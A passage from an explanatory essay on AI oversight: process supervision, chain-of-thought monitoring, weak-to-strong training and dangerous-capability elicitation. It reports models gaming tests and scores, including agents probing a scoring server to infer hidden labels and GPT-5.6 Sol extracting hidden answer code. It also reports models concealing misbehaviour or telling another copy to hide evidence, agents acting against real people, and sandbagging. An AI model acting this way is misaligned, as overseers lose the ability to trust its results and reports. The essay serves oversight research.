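Somebody still has to confirm that the Lean version matches the written one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published Lean code with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the code often imposed stronger conditions than the corresponding results in the paper, so the computer's check did not guarantee that the written proof was correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the code does contain a solution.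 OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem holds, but nobody has fully checked the steps written in the paper.

Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Most work that needs oversight, including the lawyer's contract, has no formal language in which a computer could check it.

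### Reliability and understanding

The experiments and the manuscripts both support the reliability argument for process supervision, that it leaves fewer hidden errors. This argument holds under both assumptions, because a model can make a sign error without any bad motive.

The safety argument for process supervision is that it doesn't reward strategies people fail to understand. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a developer can reward a model for computer chip layouts that use little power and space without knowing why they work, but would need detailed expertise to grade each design decision. They also suggest that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for that action. The assistant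 could still influence its users, but training would not encourage it to.

This reason remains strong under the narrow assumption, because steering users to get a better rating is specification gaming, which needs no hidden goal. The strict assumption removes that danger. People would still struggle to find honest mistakes in a strategy they couldn't follow, but that problem falls under the reliability reason.

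Grading for understanding can discourage steps that are correct but difficult. For example, the labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) call for marking a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify. A developer who followed this rule strictly might lose some of the performance that OpenAI gained.

The source of the labels also matters. If steps are scored automatically by how often they lead to the right answer, a step that works gets a high score even if people can't understand it. Such labels may still make a model more reliable, but they lose the safety benefit of rewarding reasoning that people can follow.

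### Grading the reasoning or reading it

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023, OpenAI described one benefit of process supervision as training a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. But this training may conflict with monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the chain of thought for signs of trouble.

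Suppose a coding model writes in its chain of thought that the tests are weak and that it will insert the expected results. If a grader penalises that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the plan or by no longer writing it down. The chain of thought would look the same to a later reader in both cases. A developer who wants the chain of thought to stay informative therefore has a reason not to show it to the graders.

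*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's safety report for its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI values monitoring for misalignment mainly because it shows more clearly how its models misbehave, though it also adds some protection. OpenAI also says it takes the decrease in Astra's monitorability very seriously. Such a decrease can have causes other than grading.

Without hidden goals, there is no plot to uncover, but the chain of thought may still be the easiest place to notice the plan to insert expected results. The drawback of grading therefore remains under the narrow assumption. Under the strict assumption, most of it disappears because a model would not learn to leave things out to please a grader.

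Reading the chain of thought would still help people find mistakes. If a model writes in its notes that a bound "probably holds" but presents it as obvious in the finished proof, a reader who has seen the notes knows to check that bound first. Written reasoning is only a partial guide, though, because it may not match the model's internal computation.

One compromise is to grade the finished proof step by step but not the notes. Shao and colleagues rewarded the proof and the self-assessment that follows it, so a developer could use the same kind of reward without scoring any earlier notes. People checking the work would then need access to those notes. With the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

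## Weak-to-strong generalization: learning from labels worse than the model

Grading steps still requires a grader who can recognise a bad step. If the work is too hard for any grader to do that, a developer may have to train on labels that are often wrong. Weak-to-strong research addresses this situation.

### Training a large model on a small model's labels

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a model that is far better than they are at most things. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore replaced the person with a small model. The team, at OpenAI, used base models from the GPT-4 family. These have learned to predict text but have had no further training. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The experiment had four steps:

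1. The researchers trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels.
2. The supervisor labelled the other half, making some errors.
3. The researchers trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, or the best they could expect from the student.

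They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, for a score of 0.6. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1.

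Performance gap recovered compares the student with its supervisor and doesn't account for what the large model could do before training. If the large model had already scored 80% with just a good prompt, training on the weak labels would have lowered its score by two points, but the measure would still be 0.6. Something like this happened in the chess experiments, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without training.

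### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The 22 language tasks were yes-or-no questions about things like ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In chess, the student had to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, using OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
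|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An added confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some pairs of similar size | Training a chain of models, each labelling data for the next larger one |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences, which added about 10 to 20 points |

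Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, although the researchers had trained them only to match the supervisors' labels. No single method helped on all three kinds of task.

The poor result in reward modelling matters most for oversight, because a chatbot trained with the reward model could learn to exploit its errors. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences and did not train a chatbot with it, so even a much better score would leave some doubt about whether a chatbot would exploit the remaining errors.

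### How the confidence loss works

In ordinary training, the student moves towards the supervisor's label on every example. The confidence loss moves it partly towards its own opinion instead. For a yes-or-no question, let *w* be the probability of "yes" according to the supervisor, and let *s* be the student's own answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The student then trains towards

(1 − *α*)*w* + *αs*

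The weight *α* starts at zero, so the student learns only from the supervisor at first. *α* then rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others over the first fifth of training.

Suppose the right answer is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. If the student leans towards "no" and *α* is 0.75, its target probability for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. The student therefore becomes more confident in "no", against the label. But the formula also reinforces the student's mistakes. If the supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of only 0.2 and the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.8. The method helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the students were smaller.

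The method also needs an estimate of how often "yes" is correct. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets between "yes" and "no", so they set the rounding cut-off to make half of the student's answers "yes". For a task such as finding rare security holes, a developer would have to estimate that frequency from the supervisor's unreliable labels.

### The argument in three premises

The case for weak-to-strong training is as follows:

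1. The strong model already has the skill that the task requires.
2. The labels therefore don't have to teach the skill, only to indicate which skill is wanted.
3. Training leads the model to use that skill rather than to copy the labeller's errors.

A model with hidden goals could defeat this plan even if all three premises were true, by using the skill during tests and withholding it when that suited its aims. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this by listing, among the assumptions behind their wider plan, that base models will not be deceptively aligned. They don't claim that this is true by default, but their plan already relies on something close to the narrow assumption, at least for a model that has had no further training. The method therefore has the same purpose if hidden goals are ruled out, and the three premises can still fail for other reasons.

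### Whether the model has the skill

For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples did about as well as further training on many of the language tasks. This suggests that the skill was already there and easy to draw out. (Developers who test for dangerous capabilities face a similar task.)

But the models had learned from human text, which probably contained many similar questions and answers. Nobody has written down answers that are beyond human ability, so such skills might be harder to draw out. To approximate this, Burns and colleagues used image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. They then trained these models on labels from an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The best student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between the classifier and the ceiling.

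Weak labels are unlikely to teach a model a skill it lacks. When a student model stops improving, developers cannot easily tell whether it has reached the limit of its ability or the labels have failed to elicit that ability, because measuring the limit requires correct labels.

### Whether the labels indicate the right skill

The most demanding test of the second premise is unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out a model's knowledge without any labels for the task. One method attaches "yes" and then "no" to the same claim, and looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Truth fits this description because a claim and its denial can't both be true, but other things fit it too, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the claim.

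In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to expose this problem. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train a model on correct labels for an easy task and hope it will apply the same skill to a hard one.

In one test, the methods were used to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy when the prompt also contained a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is a more salient feature for the model than punctuation or grammar.

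The results were worse for political claims. The researchers took statements from a fact-checking website and used a prompt asking whether each was factually correct. All but one type of method still gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also tested methods on the kind of data a developer might collect in practice, using a set of computer commands in which nearly all the training examples were harmless. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. That method had learned from correct labels on a much simpler task, comparing numbers. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

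The other test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method would have assigned high confidence to its answers on mathematics and low confidence to those on politics, but the methods assigned about equal confidence to both.

None of these failures requires a model to hide anything, and Canavan and colleagues explicitly exclude scheming models from their study. They also did not test weak-to-strong training, although they note that its confidence losses resemble some of the techniques they did test. Poor labels might still help where having no labels failed. If labellers made mistakes about political claims equally for both parties, their labels would still indicate that the student should not judge claims by political leaning. But if labellers tended to believe their own side, the labels would again indicate the wrong skill.

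Training on correct labels for easy examples also solves only part of the problem. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles labeled with the correct moves. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about the same as an untrained model or slightly worse.

### Whether the student copies the errors

The third premise is the most exposed to ordinary training problems. The training objective rewards the student for matching the labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student that matched them perfectly would repeat every error and recover none of the performance gap. Collecting more weak labels can therefore make a student worse.

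Researchers can detect copying by counting how often the student and supervisor agree. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 85%. They can agree on a right answer for at most 70% of the questions, so the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 15%, which is half of the supervisor's errors. In the OpenAI experiments, ordinary training often produced agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy.

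Students also tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on the language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against ground truth. The confidence loss reduced this potential gain to about 5 points.

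Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but this may not last. A small model's mistakes are apparently hard for a large model to predict, but future models, trained on a great deal of human writing, will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. As an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to each question, which made copying it trivial. On average, students then recovered 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training, compared with about 20% on the original tasks, and under 5% with the confidence loss, compared with about 80%.

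A student that could answer correctly but repeats a labeller's mistake is doing specification gaming, so this danger is fully present under the narrow assumption. The strict assumption rules it out, so weak labels would still slow the student's learning but would not teach it the labeller's habits. The case for weak-to-strong research depends more on the narrow assumption than the case for critiques or splitting does, because those methods also help a judge find honest mistakes.

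### Several skills at once

Most work needs more than one skill, and a supervisor may be better at some than at others. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen models on eight kinds of task together, including mathematics, planning, logic and science. These students did about as well as students trained on each kind separately.

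When the researchers replaced the labels for one skill with those of an even weaker model, the other skills hardly suffered. A developer can therefore use weak labels for one skill without much risk to the others. But the result also suggests that good labels for one skill won't make up for bad labels for another, so developers have to pay attention to the labels for each skill.

Zhou and colleagues also had a trained student relabel the data, then trained a new copy on those labels. The new student did worse than one trained on the supervisor's labels, even though the first student's labels were more accurate. Mixing the two sets of labels helped somewhat but was still worse than using the supervisor's alone. The researchers attribute this to the first student's overconfidence and the lack of variety in its labels. The confidence loss also trains a student on its own predictions, yet it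 succeeded, which suggests that its success may depend on the task.

Their alternative was to filter the supervisor's labels. They trained a separate model to prefer examples on which the supervisor and student agreed, used it to select labels, and trained the student a second time on those labels. With the smallest supervisor, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 30% to about 50%. Filtering made little difference for a 7-billion-parameter student, which already did well.

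### Models that search for better methods

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic with two small Qwen models as supervisor and student. The task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days testing ideas, sharing findings and sending predictions to a server, which returned the share of the gap they had recovered. Their best method recovered 97%, at a total cost of about $18,000.

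Kirgis and colleagues' agents had failed at research that only experts could judge. Here the agents could judge an idea by a single score, which suits automated research much better. But the server calculated that score from the correct labels. Although the agents could not see those labels, they could request as many scores as they wanted and keep whatever raised them. Someone supervising work that nobody can judge would have no correct labels to calculate scores from.

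The methods therefore need to work on new problems without another search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports mixed results. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much weaker for code, so the first premise did not hold there.

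The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one method and suspect that they drew out the model's initial preferences too crudely, but the project has so far produced no evidence that the large gains carry over to a commercial model.

The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed a single prediction, resubmitted the set and inferred the correct label from the change in the score. Wen and colleagues did not predict any of these tricks. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries, and that people will have to inspect both the results and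 the methods of automated researchers.

This is another example of specification gaming. The performance gap recovered depends only on the student's final accuracy, so a method can score highly without learning anything from the weak labels. A developer would need to know why such a method scored well before using it on harder work.

### Learning from noisy labels

If AI systems have no hidden goals, weak-to-strong training can look like a problem machine learning researchers have studied for decades: how to train models on noisy labels, meaning labels that contain errors. Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of learning from unreliable labels, and their confidence loss resembles a method that other researchers proposed for noisy labels in 2014.

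Whether old methods are enough depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 70% of the labels for any kind of question are right, and a student that learns the most common answer for each kind will get nearly everything right. If instead the labeller misreads every double negative, and 30% of the questions contain one, the labels are still 70% accurate, but the student that fits them best will get all of those questions wrong.

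The OpenAI team tested this with artificial errors. When they changed labels at random, students were much more accurate than the labels they had learned from. Students improved very little on their supervisors when the errors followed a pattern they could easily reproduce. A training loss designed for noisy labels gave no benefit on the real supervisors' errors. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but not once it reached 70% to 80%.

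However, research on noisy labels also covers errors that depend on the example, and one of the Anthropic agents' better methods belongs to this tradition. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each type of example and combines this with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student thinks there is a 30% chance that answer A is better than answer B, and the supervisor chooses A. If the supervisor chooses A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is, the chance that A is better rises to

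(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

When the supervisor does little better than guessing on a type of example, and those figures are 60% and 50%, the chance rises only to 34%. The method trains the student on these revised estimates, then repeats the calculation with the improved student. It recovered 78% of the gap.

The comparison with noisy labels is therefore largely fair as far as methods go, but two differences remain, neither of which depends on hidden goals. First, a student in earlier work typically had to learn the skill from the labels, whereas a large pretrained model may already be better at the task than the person labeling the data, so its disagreements with the labels are worth considering. Second, researchers usually test methods for noisy labels on a set of correct labels. No such set exists for work beyond the supervisor's ability, so a method could fail without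 anyone noticing, which Canavan and colleagues call a silent failure.

The problem is old but still unsolved. A student that recovers only 10% of the gap in reward modelling is far from a solution.

### Scarce and disputed expert labels

Weak-to-strong training is most promising where experts can supply only a few correct labels. Suppose trainee lawyers label 10,000 contract clauses as acceptable or harmful, and senior lawyers have time to label only 100. The developer trains a student model on the trainees' labels and then must decide how to use the senior lawyers' time.

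Training on weak labels could be followed by a final correction using correct labels. Burns and colleagues trained models on weak labels and then used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the models' internal activity. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on a model not trained on the weak labels and 82% for full training on correct labels. If a small number of correct labels were enough for the last step, weak labels could be used for most of the training.

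The other use is to check whether the student is more accurate than the trainees. For a yes-or-no label, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the clauses where they disagree, so the senior lawyers can ignore the rest. Suppose the student and the trainees disagree on 20% of the clauses, and the senior lawyers examine 100 of these, chosen at random. If the student is right on 70 and the trainees on the other 30, the student is more accurate by 20% × (0.7 − 0.3), or 8 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 4 and 12 points.

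This check can't find errors that the student shares with the trainees, including any it copied from them. To find those, the senior lawyers would also have to examine some clauses on which everyone agreed, and a small sample could easily miss a rare harmful error.

Disputed labels are harder to deal with than scarce ones. If two groups of doctors disagree about when a scan justifies surgery, the developer has no agreed ground truth from which to establish a ceiling or calculate the gap recovered. A student trained on one group's labels might learn good medicine or only that group's habits, and the developer could not tell which from the student's confidence. The tests on political claims suggest that a method without labels would not settle the matter either. Where possible, the developer could wait to see how patients fared. Otherwise, it would have to choose whose judgement the student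 should learn.

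## Finding a model's full capabilities in dangerous-capability evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations, like weak-to-strong research, try to draw out a model's skills, but these are skills that evaluators hope nobody will use. They test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. OpenAI compares its models with a threshold it calls High. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a model reaches this threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known threat.

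If a model gives that kind of help in a test, it has the capability. If it doesn't, it may lack the capability, or the evaluators may have failed to bring it out. A developer that takes a low score at face value may release a model without the safeguards it needs. The developer can't add them later if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify it.

In capability elicitation, evaluators use better prompts, tools or further training to find the best performance a model can reach. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times as much training compute would have.

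### Two purposes of elicitation

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as how many backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, tries to get the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate the risk.

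The third step is elicitation, which has two purposes in the essay. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a model might do on its own if something in real use triggered behaviour that the test did not. The main worry in the second case is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test to appear safe.

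If no model has hidden goals, only the first purpose still applies. A criminal who wants a dangerous skill will try to draw it out of a model whatever goals the model has, so evaluators still need to know how far the criminal could get. The model would have no reason to hide a skill from an evaluator who asked for it, though it might still behave worse in use than in the test, by mistake or because it openly pursued the wrong goal.

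Evaluation is much easier without the second purpose. Most of the essay is about sandbagging, which is hard to rule out because a model could sandbag on only a few important tasks. Redwood Research considers human-bounding elicitation fairly simple in principle, at least while the model and its surroundings stay the same. The developer has to establish whether its testers are more capable than the adversaries they represent.

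### Why a model without hidden goals can score too low

The simplest reason a model scores below its full capabilities is that it refuses to answer. When Wallace and colleagues gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

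Evaluators usually avoid refusals by testing a version of the model that the developer has trained to comply with every request. Some reluctance might remain after that training, but Redwood Research expects developers to remove most of it by including a few dangerous tasks. Outside evaluators also need to test models with fewer restrictions. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. These conditions carry risks. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

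A model may also imitate people when another method would suit it better. If an evaluator asks it to fool a detector that reads its internal activity, it might write what a person would say to the odd request instead of working out how to do it. Training on human examples can make this worse. In RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent that learned to work like the humans would check less often and lose any advantage the extra checks gave it.

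The quality of some models' answers also depends on the user. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues) cites a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who poses as a novice might therefore underestimate how much help a novice could get by claiming to be an expert.

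Finally, the developer may gain from a low score, because a high one could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer that hides its model's capabilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. This is sandbagging by people, so neither assumption about models rules it out. A developer could also get a low score without hiding anything, by testing the model briefly with a mediocre prompt and truthfully reporting the result.

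According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. Outside testers can also help find a model's full capabilities, although they often depend on the developer for access. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

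### Tools, memory and computing budgets

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. The clearest recent evidence of how much the harness matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to explore without instructions. The games are harmless, but a harness can affect the results of a dangerous-capability test in the same way.

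OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It also deleted the oldest part of the record when the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

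GPT-6 Astra took the test in September on a separate set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
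|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher one cost less. An evaluator who used the standard harness at low effort would have concluded that the model could barely play.

ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. An evaluator concerned with misuse needs the second measurement, because an attacker has no reason to use a poor harness.

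OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score because it seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a better score. Nobody has such a reason to look for a mistake when a model does badly at a dangerous task, so a developer is less likely to find this kind of error in dangerous-capability evaluations, where it matters most.

Evaluators also limit how much computing a model can use on each task, usually by counting tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI ran in parallel with the security company Irregular. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let recent models solve roughly another 8% of AISI's tasks. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million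 tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a risk threshold.

A tight token limit hides a model's most impressive results first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. For the best current models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. In tests on simulated networks, AISI also found that using more tokens required no particular technical skill from the operator, so an amateur attacker could benefit too.

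An attacker can spend the same money on several shorter attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

An attacker whose attempts each have a 5% chance of success has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If each attempt costs $10, the attacker would pay about $200 per success on average. Repeated attempts help only an attacker who can tell which one worked. This is easy when the output is a program the attacker can run, and much harder when it is advice about laboratory work.

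The benefit of more computing also depends on feedback. AISI says that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, and little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget.

### When a model cheats on the test

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, here the length of software task that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

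Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the evaluator discards the tasks where the model cheated. METR's results varied much more widely depending on how cheating was counted.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
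|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given, since the estimate is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the middle estimate has a wide interval. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

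When a model cheats on a task, evaluators don't learn whether it could have solved the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its skill at the intended task, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. In a test of hacking ability, the cheat could be informative, since someone planning a real attack might want a model that can find and exploit a flaw in its environment. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might also give a better measurement.

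Cheating is specification gaming, so this problem remains under the narrow assumption and disappears under the strict one. METR also noted that the model concealed some of its misbehaviour, and incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another copy to hide evidence. Anyone who makes the narrow assumption has to attribute this concealment to habits learned in training rather than to a hidden goal, which is a somewhat generous interpretation.

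### Drawing out a skill without expert answers

Prompts, tools and larger budgets don't always bring out a skill, so evaluators may have to train the model on the task. They then need either examples of good work for the model to copy or a judge who can recognise good work and reward it.

Both can be scarce, because few people are experts in the most dangerous subjects, their time is expensive, and a written collection of perfect answers would itself be a hazard. Wallace and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking OpenAI's o3 model to put mistakes into ordinary laboratory procedures, then training gpt-oss to find them. Since they knew where the mistakes were, they had correct answers without needing an expert for every example. But for one new test, they still needed biologists with doctorates to write questions from their own laboratory work, and 12 others to answer them as a human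 baseline.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues examined how good the examples or the judge have to be. They used models with a skill that they had deliberately hidden:

1. They took a model of about 7 billion parameters that was good at a task such as programming.
2. They trained it to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.
3. They tried to recover the skill without using the password.
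4. They compared the result with the model's performance when it did have the password.

Prompting achieved very little. Worked examples, simple jailbreaks and guesses at the password did not help unless the guess was very close.

For tasks that required long answers, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

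Poor answers were less useful. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it, much as students outperformed their supervisors in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment. But they often remained far below their full ability, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic trained the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

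The researchers then trained the locked model without good examples, rewarding it for correct attempts at problems. This recovered most of its skill in programming and criticising code, provided some early attempts were good enough to reward. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were often almost no correct attempts to reward.

In related experiments, some of the same researchers trained a locked mathematics model 200 times on the same two poor solutions. The model memorised them and became substantially better at other problems. Neither training on varied poor solutions nor adding random noise to the model had this effect. One partial explanation is that parts of a poor solution are still right, and the model's hidden skill helps it predict them. When the researchers left those parts out of the training, the effect fell by about half.

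These results were preliminary, and the method failed with some models and tasks, so evaluators can't rely on it. It still poses a problem for them. The method needs no expert answers, so an attacker could try it as easily as an evaluator could, and nobody would have guessed beforehand that it might work.

The password experiments were designed with sandbagging models in mind, but they also apply when ordinary prompts fail to reveal a skill that the model isn't deliberately hiding. The experiments may make elicitation look too easy, because the researchers trained the models to be good at the task before hiding the skill, which probably made it easier to recover. In a smaller experiment, models that had learned the locked behaviour from the start needed two to four times as many examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not test the case where a developer actively tries to defeat an auditor's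 training.

Their rewards were also based on correct answers, so the judge never made a mistake. With a fallible judge, training may teach a model to exploit the judge's errors, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. If the same judge then scored the test, the evaluator could report a large improvement when the model had only become more persuasive.

Redwood Research suggests that this may become a serious problem only when models are far better than people, because a person can spend a week judging what an agent produced in five minutes. But a model may surpass its graders in one respect long before it surpasses them in general. For example, it might recognise who writes an anonymous account from their style, which a hurried grader probably couldn't confirm. A critic or a good way to split the question could help that grader, for the same reasons they help a lawyer with a long contract.

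### OpenAI's attempt to simulate an attacker

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most thorough published attempt to measure what an attacker could extract from a model. Before the model's release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed the attacker was a technically skilled group that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

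The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained it in biology, using specialist questions and practice at searching the web, and in cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. In these challenges, the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

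The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same.

The cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, and web searches seldom helped. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. On harder exercises in simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. None of the several other techniques the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. A well-resourced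 attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

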